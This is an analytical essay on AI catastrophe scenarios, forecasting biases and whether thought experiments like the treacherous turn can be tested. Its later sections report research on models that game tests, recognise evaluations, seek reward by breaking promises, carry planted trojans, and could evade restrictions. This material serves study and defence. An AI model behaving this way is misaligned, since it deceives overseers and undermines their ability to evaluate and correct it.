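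The most damaging finding is the omission of chips, money and politics, because a forecast of runaway AI depends on all three. The criticism about consciousness applies only to papers whose arguments rely on machine consciousness, which the paperclip maximiser and the treacherous turn do not require. Bareis and colleagues also object to dramatic language, but they searched for phrases such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI", so their method favoured papers that used such language. They give no count for most of their findings, so a "considerable proportion" could mean a quarter of the papers or most of them.

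They acknowledge that the databases leave out part of the field, including many critics. The search also predates *AI 2027*. The complaint about missing conditions applies much less to that scenario, which takes chips, companies and politics into account. The critics and the scenario writers agree on this point. Bareis and colleagues accept that speculation can stimulate the imagination if it starts from what is known about the present.

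Their conclusion, however, goes further than their evidence. They think these futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones, than to plausible risks that policymakers should prioritise. Weak arguments in 81 papers are a good reason not to rely on those papers, but they do not show that the danger is small, since someone else may have a better argument for the danger.

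### Science fiction, religion and money

Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher, is more hostile, and traces speculation about AI to three sources. The first is engineers who grew up on science fiction and try to build what they read about. The second is the idea of the singularity, which, like some religions, offers immortality and a final transformation of the world. Grba adds that one can often replace "superintelligence" with "deity" in these stories without changing their meaning. The third is the benefit to AI companies, because a frightening product sounds powerful, and a company that warns of the danger can argue that only responsible firms like itself should have a licence to build it.

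Critics disagree about how important the money is. In the discussion with Hendrix, the philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and now opposes it, said profit was at most half the explanation. According to Torres, the founders of DeepMind started the company because they already believed superintelligence would be the most important event in history. If so, at least some of the people who warn about AI are sincere.

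In response to the comparison with science fiction, Kokotajlo told Sun that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, whereas his team did a lot of research and was trying to predict what would happen. This is a real difference in purpose, but it does not make the forecast accurate. He took the commercial objection more seriously and said it sometimes kept him up at night. AI companies might quote *AI 2027* to investors, or use the Chinese rivals in the scenario as an excuse to neglect safety. He published anyway because he thought the companies would find another excuse, and that the public could not avoid a danger no one discussed.

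A more general reply is that the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the ring because of later evidence. Wiener's point about machines that act too quickly for their operators would be just as good if he had never mentioned a fairy tale. Grba's article includes Bankman-Fried's fraud and an offensive email that Bostrom wrote in 1996, but neither bears on whether an AI could deceive its makers.

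A claim's origins matter more when a reader has to take it on trust. For example, *AI 2027* has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election. Kokotajlo explained that the team had asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and made its best guess. A reader cannot check the reasoning behind such a guess, and has to consider who made it, what they wanted, and how often they had been right before.

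## Does more detail make an account better, or only more believable?

A dated story like *AI 2027* contains dozens of guesses, such as the winner of the 2028 election, and each is another way for the story to be wrong. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% a step, it is about 35%. Adding an eleventh step lowers these figures unless that step is certain to follow. Yet readers often find an account more likely when it includes more detail.

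### Experiments on detail and belief

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations, also in 1983. Any future with both events includes the suspension, so the combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone. Judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of the events alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

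Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, published in 1983, gave similar results for 245 Canadian students. They put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, and the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. Adding a motive, like adding a cause, can also make an event seem more likely. In a problem about a businessman under police investigation, 23% of students thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The figure rose to 50% when the statement included a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police.

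One defence of the forecasters in Istanbul is that each saw only one version of the question, and those asked about the suspension alone may not have thought of Poland. If so, their estimate was too low, and the detailed version corrected an oversight. The experiment shows that the two groups' answers are inconsistent, but not which group was further from the truth.

This defence does not apply to people who saw both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher one. When Tversky and Kahneman instead asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% of students made the mistake. The rate fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Counting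 cases seems to help people notice that one group is part of the other.

An event can also become more believable without any added cause or motive. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the result of the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's record were no different. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the imagined event, which made no difference. Carroll concluded that people judge an event to be likely if they can easily imagine it. If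 so, a vivid scenario can seem more likely even to readers who learn nothing from its reasoning.

Imagining several futures does not necessarily cancel the effect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario consultants' claim that writing full stories about a wider range of futures cures overconfidence. Before the exercise, which covered the futures of Canada and Japan, his experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards the total was higher, because each story had made its own outcome seem likelier and the experts had not lowered the others to match. Econlib (2006) describes this as an exception to Tetlock's main finding that open-minded "foxes" predict better than "hedgehogs" who rely on one theory. Openness to many possibilities usually helps, but here it led people to believe too many stories at once.

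### What detail is good for

None of this makes a vague account better than a detailed one. "AI may escape human control" is more probable than any particular story about how it happens, but also much harder to examine. A writer who describes the escape has to decide, for example, whether the AI still needs people to run its power stations, and a critic can then object to the answer. Writing out the details also exposed the gap in Plan A's treaty inspections.

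Detail also gives planners something to act on. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution report on fictional scenarios in security policy, cites Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise in which American policymakers faced an imagined smallpox attack. The policymakers discovered that hospitals could not cope with a surge of patients, that state and federal authorities disagreed about what to do, and that officials had to treat the public as participants in the response as well as victims. These lessons were useful even if a smallpox attack was very unlikely, since hospitals could face a surge of patients for other reasons.

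Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, complain that AI safety researchers mostly describe loss of control in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms", that is, from general principles instead of evidence. They think Yudkowsky and Bostrom show that a catastrophe is conceivable, but that a government cannot tell from these arguments what to do about it. They find the same gap in more recent surveys of AI risk. One warns that an AI's goals could conflict with human interests but doesn't specify how the AI would then cause large-scale damage. Dubber and Lazar worry that readers of such arguments will decide it is safe to wait for clearer signs of danger.

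Their own paper is about military AI systems that carry out cyberattacks without human direction. Because they specify the likely targets, such as electricity, fuel and water, they can recommend backup equipment that works without computers. A general warning about superintelligence does not lead to any such recommendation.

It is fair to call Bostrom's treacherous turn vague, because he does not describe the final attack. The complaint is less fair to *AI 2027*, which specifies a biological weapon. But when a writer does describe a specific route to disaster, critics can call the account far-fetched. Defending against that route might not help much either, since a superintelligence blocked on one route might find another. To answer both criticisms, a writer has to distinguish the probability of the specific story from the probability that any story like it comes true.

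### One story and its class

Suppose someone describes thirty ways AI could cause a catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, and no two can both happen. A sceptic would be right to dismiss each story as very unlikely, but the chance that one of them happens is 30%, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. If the stories were independent instead, the chance of at least one happening would be slightly lower, at 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

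This explains how someone can reject every detail of the Sable story and still worry about AI takeover. It does not show that the worry is justified, because that would still require thirty actual stories and a reason to give each one a 1% chance. If vivid writing raises each estimate from 1% to 3%, the total rises from 30% to 90%, and Tetlock's experts made this kind of error. A critic could also write thirty stories in which humanity survives, and the probabilities of the two sets cannot add up to more than 100%.

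Tversky and Kahneman noticed a related weakness in judging probabilities by scenario. People think an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, is more likely than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. A plausible story about a successful AI treaty may therefore make success seem more likely than failure, although any of many small problems could make the treaty fail.

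### Carlsmith's six premises

In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability of a whole class of disasters in which AI systems seek power that people did not intend them to have. He divided the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
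|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still seem worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
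| The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's premises are much less detailed than a story. They include no company, weapon or date except 2070, so his estimate of about 5% covers every story that fits all six premises. A reader who disagrees with the estimate can also identify which premise they dispute. But modest disagreements can change the result substantially. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives about 12%. By 2022, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

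Yudkowsky argues that long chains of this kind tend to produce estimates that are too low, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In a well-known example from August 2015, Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result cannot prove that 2% was wrong, but the method was weak because a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher than it looked then.

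The same difficulty arises with Carlsmith's fifth premise. By then, AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, which suggests that controlling it is hard and that people used it anyway. Someone who gave the premise a probability of 40% while picturing the world of 2021 has gone too low. But a disaster of that size might also frighten governments into acting, which would be a reason to lower the estimate. The estimate has to account for both, and it is hard to imagine four premises coming true before judging the fifth.

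People also hesitate to call any stage nearly certain. If a forecaster never gives a stage more than 90%, a chain of ten stages gets at most 35%, even if every stage is bound to happen. And a chain leaves out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith's 5% is not an estimate of all the risk from AI, because his premises don't cover a catastrophe in which criminals deliberately misuse an obedient system.

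These are faults in the numbers people choose, since multiplying them is correct if each takes the earlier stages as given. They can lead someone who divides a story into many stages to underestimate its probability, whereas the conjunction fallacy is likely to make someone who judges a detailed story as a whole overestimate it. Comparing the two kinds of estimate is a useful check, and if they differ by a factor of ten, at least one needs revising.

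### Classifying the ways to survive

A different approach is to ask how humanity could avoid disaster. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four main ways, and think that people who dismiss the risk should have to explain which of them they expect:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
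- People reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Each way of surviving has its own difficulty. A scientific barrier would have to withstand well-funded work by many talented people. A ban would require worldwide agreement among competitors who all want the benefits of AI. An AI's goals may conflict with ours if it needs the same resources we do. Detection has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful. The paper uses "survive" for a period of a few thousand years, and counts a drastic fall in population or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as a failure to survive.

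Disaster happens only if all four fail, so its probability is the product of four chances of failure, each of which takes the earlier failures as given. The paper works this out for several imaginary people:

| Chance that this saves humanity if the previous ones fail | Pessimist | Alignment fan | Moderate optimist | Strong optimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers | 10% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
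| A ban | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| The AI's goals | 10% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Detecting and disabling dangerous AI | 10% | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| **Chance of destruction** | **66%** | **22%** | **6.25%** | **0.01%** |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their figures for each way of surviving differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues point out that multiplying compounds disagreements in this way. They still think the risk is at least 5%, because the difficulties they describe make the strong optimist's figures unreasonable. For example, someone who gives barriers and bans together an 80% chance of success must give the other two together more than 75% to keep the risk below 5%.

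This classification avoids one of the problems with Carlsmith's chain. Nobody has to list the routes to destruction, such as a virus, a war or slow economic decline, because the calculation uses only the chances that something prevents disaster. But leaving out a route to survival makes the estimated risk too high. If the moderate optimist added a fifth way to survive with a 50% chance, the risk would halve to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues allow for "other survival stories", but see no obvious reason why adding them would vindicate the strong optimist. The multiple-stage problem also remains, since people have to imagine a world in which three protections have failed before they estimate the fourth.

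The classification also helps with planning, because different ways of surviving call for different policies. For example, someone who relies on a ban might want campaigners ready to use a serious AI accident to win support for it, while someone who relies on detection would put more effort into preventing the accident.

### Separating storytellers from estimators

People who have spent months on a story are poorly placed to judge its probability. Carpenter and colleagues therefore propose that different people write the story and judge how likely it is. In their procedure, dark speculation, an agency writes a detailed account of a catastrophe and sends it to experienced insurance underwriters, who estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency combines these figures with estimates for past catastrophes, publishes the result, and begins another story.

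The model calculates expected losses by multiplying how often a kind of event happens by its average cost. If underwriters expect a certain kind of AI-assisted attack once in fifty years, at an average cost of $100 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. An analyst who studies only past events might have a 30% chance of thinking of this attack anyway. Such analysts would then include $0.6 billion a year on average and miss the other $1.4 billion. If the underwriters' figures are right, the model shows how much an organisation can underestimate its risk by not imagining new events.

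The agency should write stories that include a moment when someone could have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. The story includes the terrorist's questions to the AI and the search for a laboratory, so a government can consider monitoring for such questions and checking laboratories. A bare estimate of the chance of a chemical attack would not suggest either measure.

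Carpenter and colleagues expect the separation to restrain exaggeration too, because underwriters can read a frightening story sceptically and give it a very low frequency. They admit that anxious underwriters could instead alarm a regulator into banning a useful technology. The Istanbul experiment is another reason for doubt, because the story about Poland affected the forecasters' estimates even though they hadn't written it. An agency could reduce this danger by also asking a separate group about the outcome without the story, and by asking for numbers of cases instead of percentages.

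The underwriters also need to know which class of events to price. The Atlanta car bomb in the American insurance exercise had an exact place and time, and the probability of exactly that event is practically zero. The detail helps insurers calculate the damage, but to estimate the frequency, they should consider all similar bombs in similar cities.

The procedure includes no check against real catastrophes, and careful estimates cannot replace one. By design, the model also leaves out harm that builds up slowly. Carpenter and colleagues mention that a hostile AI might read the published stories and choose an attack that nobody had imagined. They suggest keeping some stories secret, though this would make it harder for experts to share what they learn.

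### Writing rival scenarios

Montgomery and Nelson warn officials who have begun to use fiction and war games to think about AI that more detailed and vivid scenarios will seem more likely, and that frightening ones can make people ignore probability altogether. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, investigators blamed a "failure of imagination", and many officials responded by asking what could happen instead of what was likely. Montgomery and Nelson think this can be valuable, but they recommend that governments commission a varied set of scenarios, because a planner who has only one tends to treat it as the starting point for every later estimate.

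Their best example is RAND, where 90% of the nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, a very unlikely way for a war to start. Planning for that case encouraged governments to keep weapons ready to launch at short notice, which increased the danger of an accidental war. RAND had many scenarios, but they were too alike for comparing them to reveal the mistake. The same could happen with AI if every team assumes a race between two countries.

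The report's example from AI is weaker. It calls the paperclip apocalypse "extraordinarily implausible" and says it distracts people from more likely dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. But Bostrom's machine also seizes power, in order to make paperclips.

Montgomery and Nelson also advise writers to change as little about the world as possible and to rely on capabilities that already exist. This rule keeps out convenient inventions like the molecular factories in the Sable story. But when a technology is changing quickly, the rule can also exclude what actually happens. A planner who followed it strictly in 2020 would have left out the AI agents of 2026. Writers could keep the rule's benefit by writing some scenarios that follow it and some that break it in one clearly stated way.

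Montgomery and Nelson acknowledge that officials can still fix on a favourite when given a varied set of scenarios, and Tetlock's experts came to believe in too many futures at once. Planners who want probabilities therefore need to make them add up to 100%, and to leave room for futures that nobody has written. Suppose a planner reads four rival stories and gives them 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%, a total of 130%. Dividing each figure by 1.3 brings the total to 100%, with 31% for the favourite, but leaves no probability for any other future. If the planner first sets aside 30% for "something else" and scales the four stories to fit the remaining 70%, the favourite falls to about 22%.

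## Can a thought experiment about AI be shown wrong?

A planner who assigns a probability to a story should revise that probability when new evidence arrives. Anyone can compare the dated predictions in *AI 2027* with events as the dates pass. Bostrom's cases have no dates, so a critic first has to decide whether to challenge the logic of the case, a premise about how people build AI systems, or a prediction that someone has drawn from the case.

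### What a critic can refute

A critic can refute a thought experiment's logic without data by showing that the premises could all be true and the conclusion false. For example, in Bostrom's definition of the treacherous turn, which Joe Carlsmith quotes in *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI becomes more cooperative as it gets smarter. It doesn't follow that an AI whose behaviour keeps improving is probably treacherous, because a loyal AI could improve in the same way.

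Only a logical argument can challenge the orthogonality thesis. For example, a proof that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is self-contradictory would seriously weaken it. The existence of kind superintelligences, even many of them, would not refute it.

Observation can show that a premise about how people build AI is false. The treacherous turn assumes that an AI's makers can judge its goal only from its behaviour. If engineers learned to read goals reliably from a network's internal settings, that premise would be false for every system whose goals they could read. The argument would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to those systems.

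The prediction that an AI will some day turn on its makers is also about the world, but it has no date, so only its coming true could settle it. Bostrom's definition of this "treacherous turn" makes testing even harder. His AI "strikes, forms a singleton", meaning it becomes a single power without rivals. Read strictly, this excludes an AI that attacks and loses, so no one could safely observe a treacherous turn in a laboratory. Carlsmith adds that the definition does not require the early good behaviour to be part of a plan, although other writers use the term only for deliberate betrayal. People who want to test the prediction therefore need to agree in advance on what would count as a treacherous turn.

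Researchers can also divide the scenario into parts. Grey and Segerie identify three abilities that a deliberate treacherous turn needs: deceiving people, understanding one's own situation and planning strategically. Researchers can test for each ability, and Grey and Segerie think current systems already show all three to some degree. A system with all three might be able to carry out a treacherous turn, but it would still need a reason to do so.

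### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

Bayes's rule shows how much an observation should change a belief. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that their new system is treacherous. They expect a sound system, one that shares their aims, to behave well in 99% of trials. They expect a treacherous one to behave well in 95%, since it is trying to look sound and only occasionally slips. After one trial with good behaviour, the chance that the system is treacherous is

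(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 9.6%.

The same result is easier to see with 1,000 systems, of which 100 are treacherous and 900 are sound. In one trial, 95 of the treacherous systems and 891 of the sound ones behave well. For an engineer who knows only that a system behaved well, the chance that it is treacherous is therefore 95 in 986, or 9.6%.

A better test is one that treacherous systems often fail. If half of treacherous systems and 95% of sound systems pass, a pass lowers the probability that a system is treacherous from 10% to 5.5%.

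A test can also make things worse. Grey and Segerie illustrate the treacherous turn with Shakespeare's King Lear, who divides his kingdom according to how well his daughters declare their love. The two elder daughters flatter him, receive everything and then turn him out into a storm. The youngest, who does love him, refuses to compete and gets nothing. If flatterers pass such a test 95% of the time and honest people only half the time, a pass should increase suspicion.

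| Test | Sound systems that pass | Treacherous systems that pass | Suspicion after a pass | Suspicion after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good behaviour | 99% | 95% | 9.6% | 36% |
| A test that is hard to fake | 95% | 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| Lear's test | 50% | 95% | 17% | 1% |

In the first row, a single lapse raises the suspicion from 10% to 36%, whereas a pass hardly lowers it. Weighted by their probabilities, 1.4% for a lapse and 98.6% for a pass, the two changes must balance, so the average suspicion stays at 10%. Anyone who treats misbehaviour as evidence of treachery must therefore also treat good behaviour as evidence against it, however slight.

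Repeating a test helps only if the results are independent. Five independent passes on the hard-to-fake test would lower the estimated probability that the system is treacherous from 10% to about 0.4%. But if treacherous systems pass because they recognise the test, they will probably recognise it again, and the later passes add very little.

Some recent models recognise tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing that they were being tested to nearly matching American ones. Noticing can also change what a model does, as peralice found in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). In one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions included a line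 saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. Someone who had seen only the attempts with that line would have thought Fable 5.2 much more honest than it was, though the experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative.

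OpenAI describes how a model may correctly work out that it is in a safety test and still fail it by guessing wrongly what the test rewards. It might assume, for example, that it should obey every instruction, when the right response is to refuse a dangerous one. A treacherous system could make the same mistake, which is a reason to expect its pass rate to be below 100%.

### Attempts at a test

The most direct attempt to produce a treacherous turn came from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that stay dormant until a trigger appears. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme's evaluation team planted them. In one exercise, a small AI agent learned to cross a grid to a green square without stepping on lava. The team changed its rewards so that whenever it saw five lava squares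 in the shape of a cross, it was rewarded for walking into one of them instead. An agent trained this way behaves normally until the cross appears, then heads for the lava.

The team also tested whether a treacherous turn would develop without anyone planting it. They built simple environments in which a signal or another agent represented the human observer, and set the rewards to favour such a turn. They saw none arise naturally, although they could easily plant similar behaviour by tampering with the training data or having an agent imitate examples.

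This is evidence against the idea that a treacherous turn develops whenever it would earn more reward. It is much weaker evidence against Bostrom's case, because a small program in a toy world doesn't understand, as Bostrom's AI does, that its makers would change it if they knew its goal. The team also used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that strengthens only behaviour an agent happens to try, and these agents may never have tried turning at the right moment. The planted version shows that a network can behave well under observation and badly afterwards, but the people who trained it gave it that plan.

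TrojAI also tested ways of finding trojans, which is relevant to the premise that makers can judge an AI only from its behaviour. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in a network's internal settings without running it. This was quick but worked much better on small models than on large ones. Reese and colleagues regard large language models as an unsolved problem. The premise is therefore doubtful for some small networks, but TrojAI's methods did not refute it for the systems that people worry about most.

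Experiments on language models come closer to Bostrom's case. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave the same way, so good scores don't show which kind the developers have.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking by changing what the models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task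 that the models could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap in honesty grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A model whose honesty did not depend on the grader would have shown no gap, so the idea that training had taught o3 to follow its grader could have failed this test. The later version was honest 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so a developer who saw only those results might have trusted it.

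The experiment supports Bostrom's more modest conclusion, that good behaviour may not show that an AI shares its makers' aims. It most resembles his variant in which an AI tries to please its sponsor and behaves well until it finds a better way to do so. But o3 only had to choose whether to break a promise in order to finish a short task. It had no chance to gain power, and the experiment did not show that it was waiting for one. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect another goal, and only the second kind resembles the AI in Bostrom's main story.

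That AI also needs to understand how its makers might change it. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about this without being prompted. It considered, for example, that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more likely later. *AI can be gradient aware without doing gradient hacking* compares this to people repeating a task in order to remember it.

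Bostrom assumed this kind of understanding when he described the treacherous turn in 2014. Højmark and Newman have now seen signs of it in a real model, GLM-5.3, but the goals the model was protecting seemed to be ones its developers wanted. The same reasoning would help an AI keep its goals whether it was loyal or treacherous, so the finding makes both scenarios more realistic without favouring either.

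Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. Researchers have begun to replace such guesses with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. If it works for the largest models, people could use it to test premises about what training produces. Until now, they have mostly defended those premises with informal arguments.

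### Are stories of AI doom unfalsifiable?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the best-known version of the charge that these thought experiments can't be shown wrong. The reviewers founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI. They think the book offers parables when it should offer a theory that makes testable predictions about today's systems. They don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. When Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a friendly chatbot may only be playing a role, the reviewers compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of trying to poison everyone.

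The comparison is less helpful than it looks. A poisoner and a kind colleague would both bring cookies, so the cookies are weak evidence either way. People eat them because they know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners. In Bayesian terms, they are reassured by the low prior probability of poisoning, and no one has comparable experience with superintelligence. But Barnett and colleagues are right that the mere possibility of a hidden motive does not justify a high prior either.

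*Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a reply by a commenter called S.K., adds that no existing AI could take over or survive without people. An AI that wanted to take over would therefore gain nothing by trying, so both sides should expect to see no attempts. This is a good reply about takeover attempts, but Yudkowsky and Soares should still make predictions about smaller things, such as how often models deceive people when deception would benefit the model.

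Both sides are also somewhat inconsistent about evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail and cheating by AI models in support of their theory, so they have to accept ordinary good behaviour as at least slight evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also say that the friendliness of current models is evidence against it, which would mean that the theory makes some predictions.

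Some defenders argue that whether a theory is falsifiable depends on what it is compared with. Suppose one person expects AI to become powerful and kill everyone, and another expects it to become just as powerful and do no harm. If they agree about everything before that point, no earlier observation can favour either view, and both are equally open to the charge of being unfalsifiable. Critics answer that someone who is nearly certain of disaster should have some insight into AI that leads to unusual predictions along the way. This demand is fair, and it gets stronger as confidence rises. Someone who gives disaster a 10% chance because the question is hard to settle needs much less evidence than someone who gives it 95%.

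The claim in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is falsifiable in the strict sense. It would be wrong if someone built a superintelligence by current methods and people were still alive decades later. But no one could run this test safely, and if the claim were right, no one would survive to record the result.

A thought experiment's premises are easier to test than its conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces motives developers cannot predict, just as evolution produced a human taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could adjust only genes, while AI training adjusts every connection in the network, so developers largely get what they train for. The o3 experiment partly supports both views, because training shaped the model closely, but towards what the grader rewarded, even where the developers wanted something else. A useful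 prediction therefore requires specifying whether "what they train for" means what the developers intend or what the grader rewards.

Barnett and colleagues also deny that there will be a sharp line between AIs too weak to do harm and AIs too strong to stop. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice problems and correct them. That expectation is testable too. It would be much more plausible if developers caught many small acts of disobedience and their corrections also worked in situations the models did not recognise as tests, and less plausible if the corrections mainly taught models to recognise when they needed to behave well.

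They take more seriously the risks that already have precedents, such as reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. But a familiar fault like this can spread to more of a model's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of an open model that others had trained to reward hack, and found that beliefs about the grader shifted these models' behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. This is still far from human extinction, but it is the kind of intermediate evidence the Mechanize review asked for.

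### Models that may be too simple

If experiments with a superintelligence are too dangerous, researchers might study a simplified model of one instead. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what such a model would have to include. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, but they take no position on whether AI will cause extinction.

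They explain their method with an argument about a rocket. Alice points her rocket at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model that settles this disagreement can be inaccurate in many ways, but it must let the Moon move. If the Moon stands still in the model, the rocket always hits it, so the result has no bearing on Bob's objection.

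Kovarik and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a common argument for extinction. It holds that people cannot specify their values perfectly, that an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to take the world apart for resources, that people would not survive this, and that a powerful enough AI could get round any restrictions. A model that can test this argument has to meet four conditions:

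- Ideas such as "human" and "harm" cannot be basic parts of the model. If the AI simply chooses between buttons labelled "help" and "harm", the difficulty of specifying values has disappeared.
- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything in its world.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. A crash in a boat-racing game is not enough.
- The AI must have at least one realistic way round its restrictions.

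They illustrate the last condition with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot might persuade someone to act for it, build a second robot from its own parts, damage its cameras so it cannot see the chalk, or find a method no one foresaw.

A rigorous proof would also require experts to work out the AI's best strategy, which they can do for some versions of poker but not for the real world. Each of the four conditions complicates the model and makes the proof harder. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suspect that a model simple enough to solve may leave out what creates the danger, while experiments realistic enough to include it may require building a dangerous AI. If so, the risk could be real even though current scientific methods can't detect it. They have shown that several obvious candidate models fail, but not that no suitable model exists.

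The conditions apply equally to reassuring and alarming results, so using this argument to dismiss only the reassuring ones would be a misuse. In TrojAI's lava grids, harm is a labelled square and the agent cannot dismantle its world. Whether or not the agent makes a treacherous turn in such a grid is therefore poor evidence about whether people are in danger of extinction.

Kovarik and colleagues are more hopeful about dividing the question into smaller ones. One team could study whether training gives AI systems unintended goals, and another whether a capable system can get around a particular restriction. Each team could use a much simpler model than the whole argument requires. Researchers would still have to show that the results hold when one powerful system has both unintended goals and the ability to get around restrictions.

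## How well have scenario forecasts matched events?

One scenario forecast about AI, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 looks like*, has now run its full course.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 story

Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the story's publication date might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander had worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), a more independent check, identified 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and graded each one.

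| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

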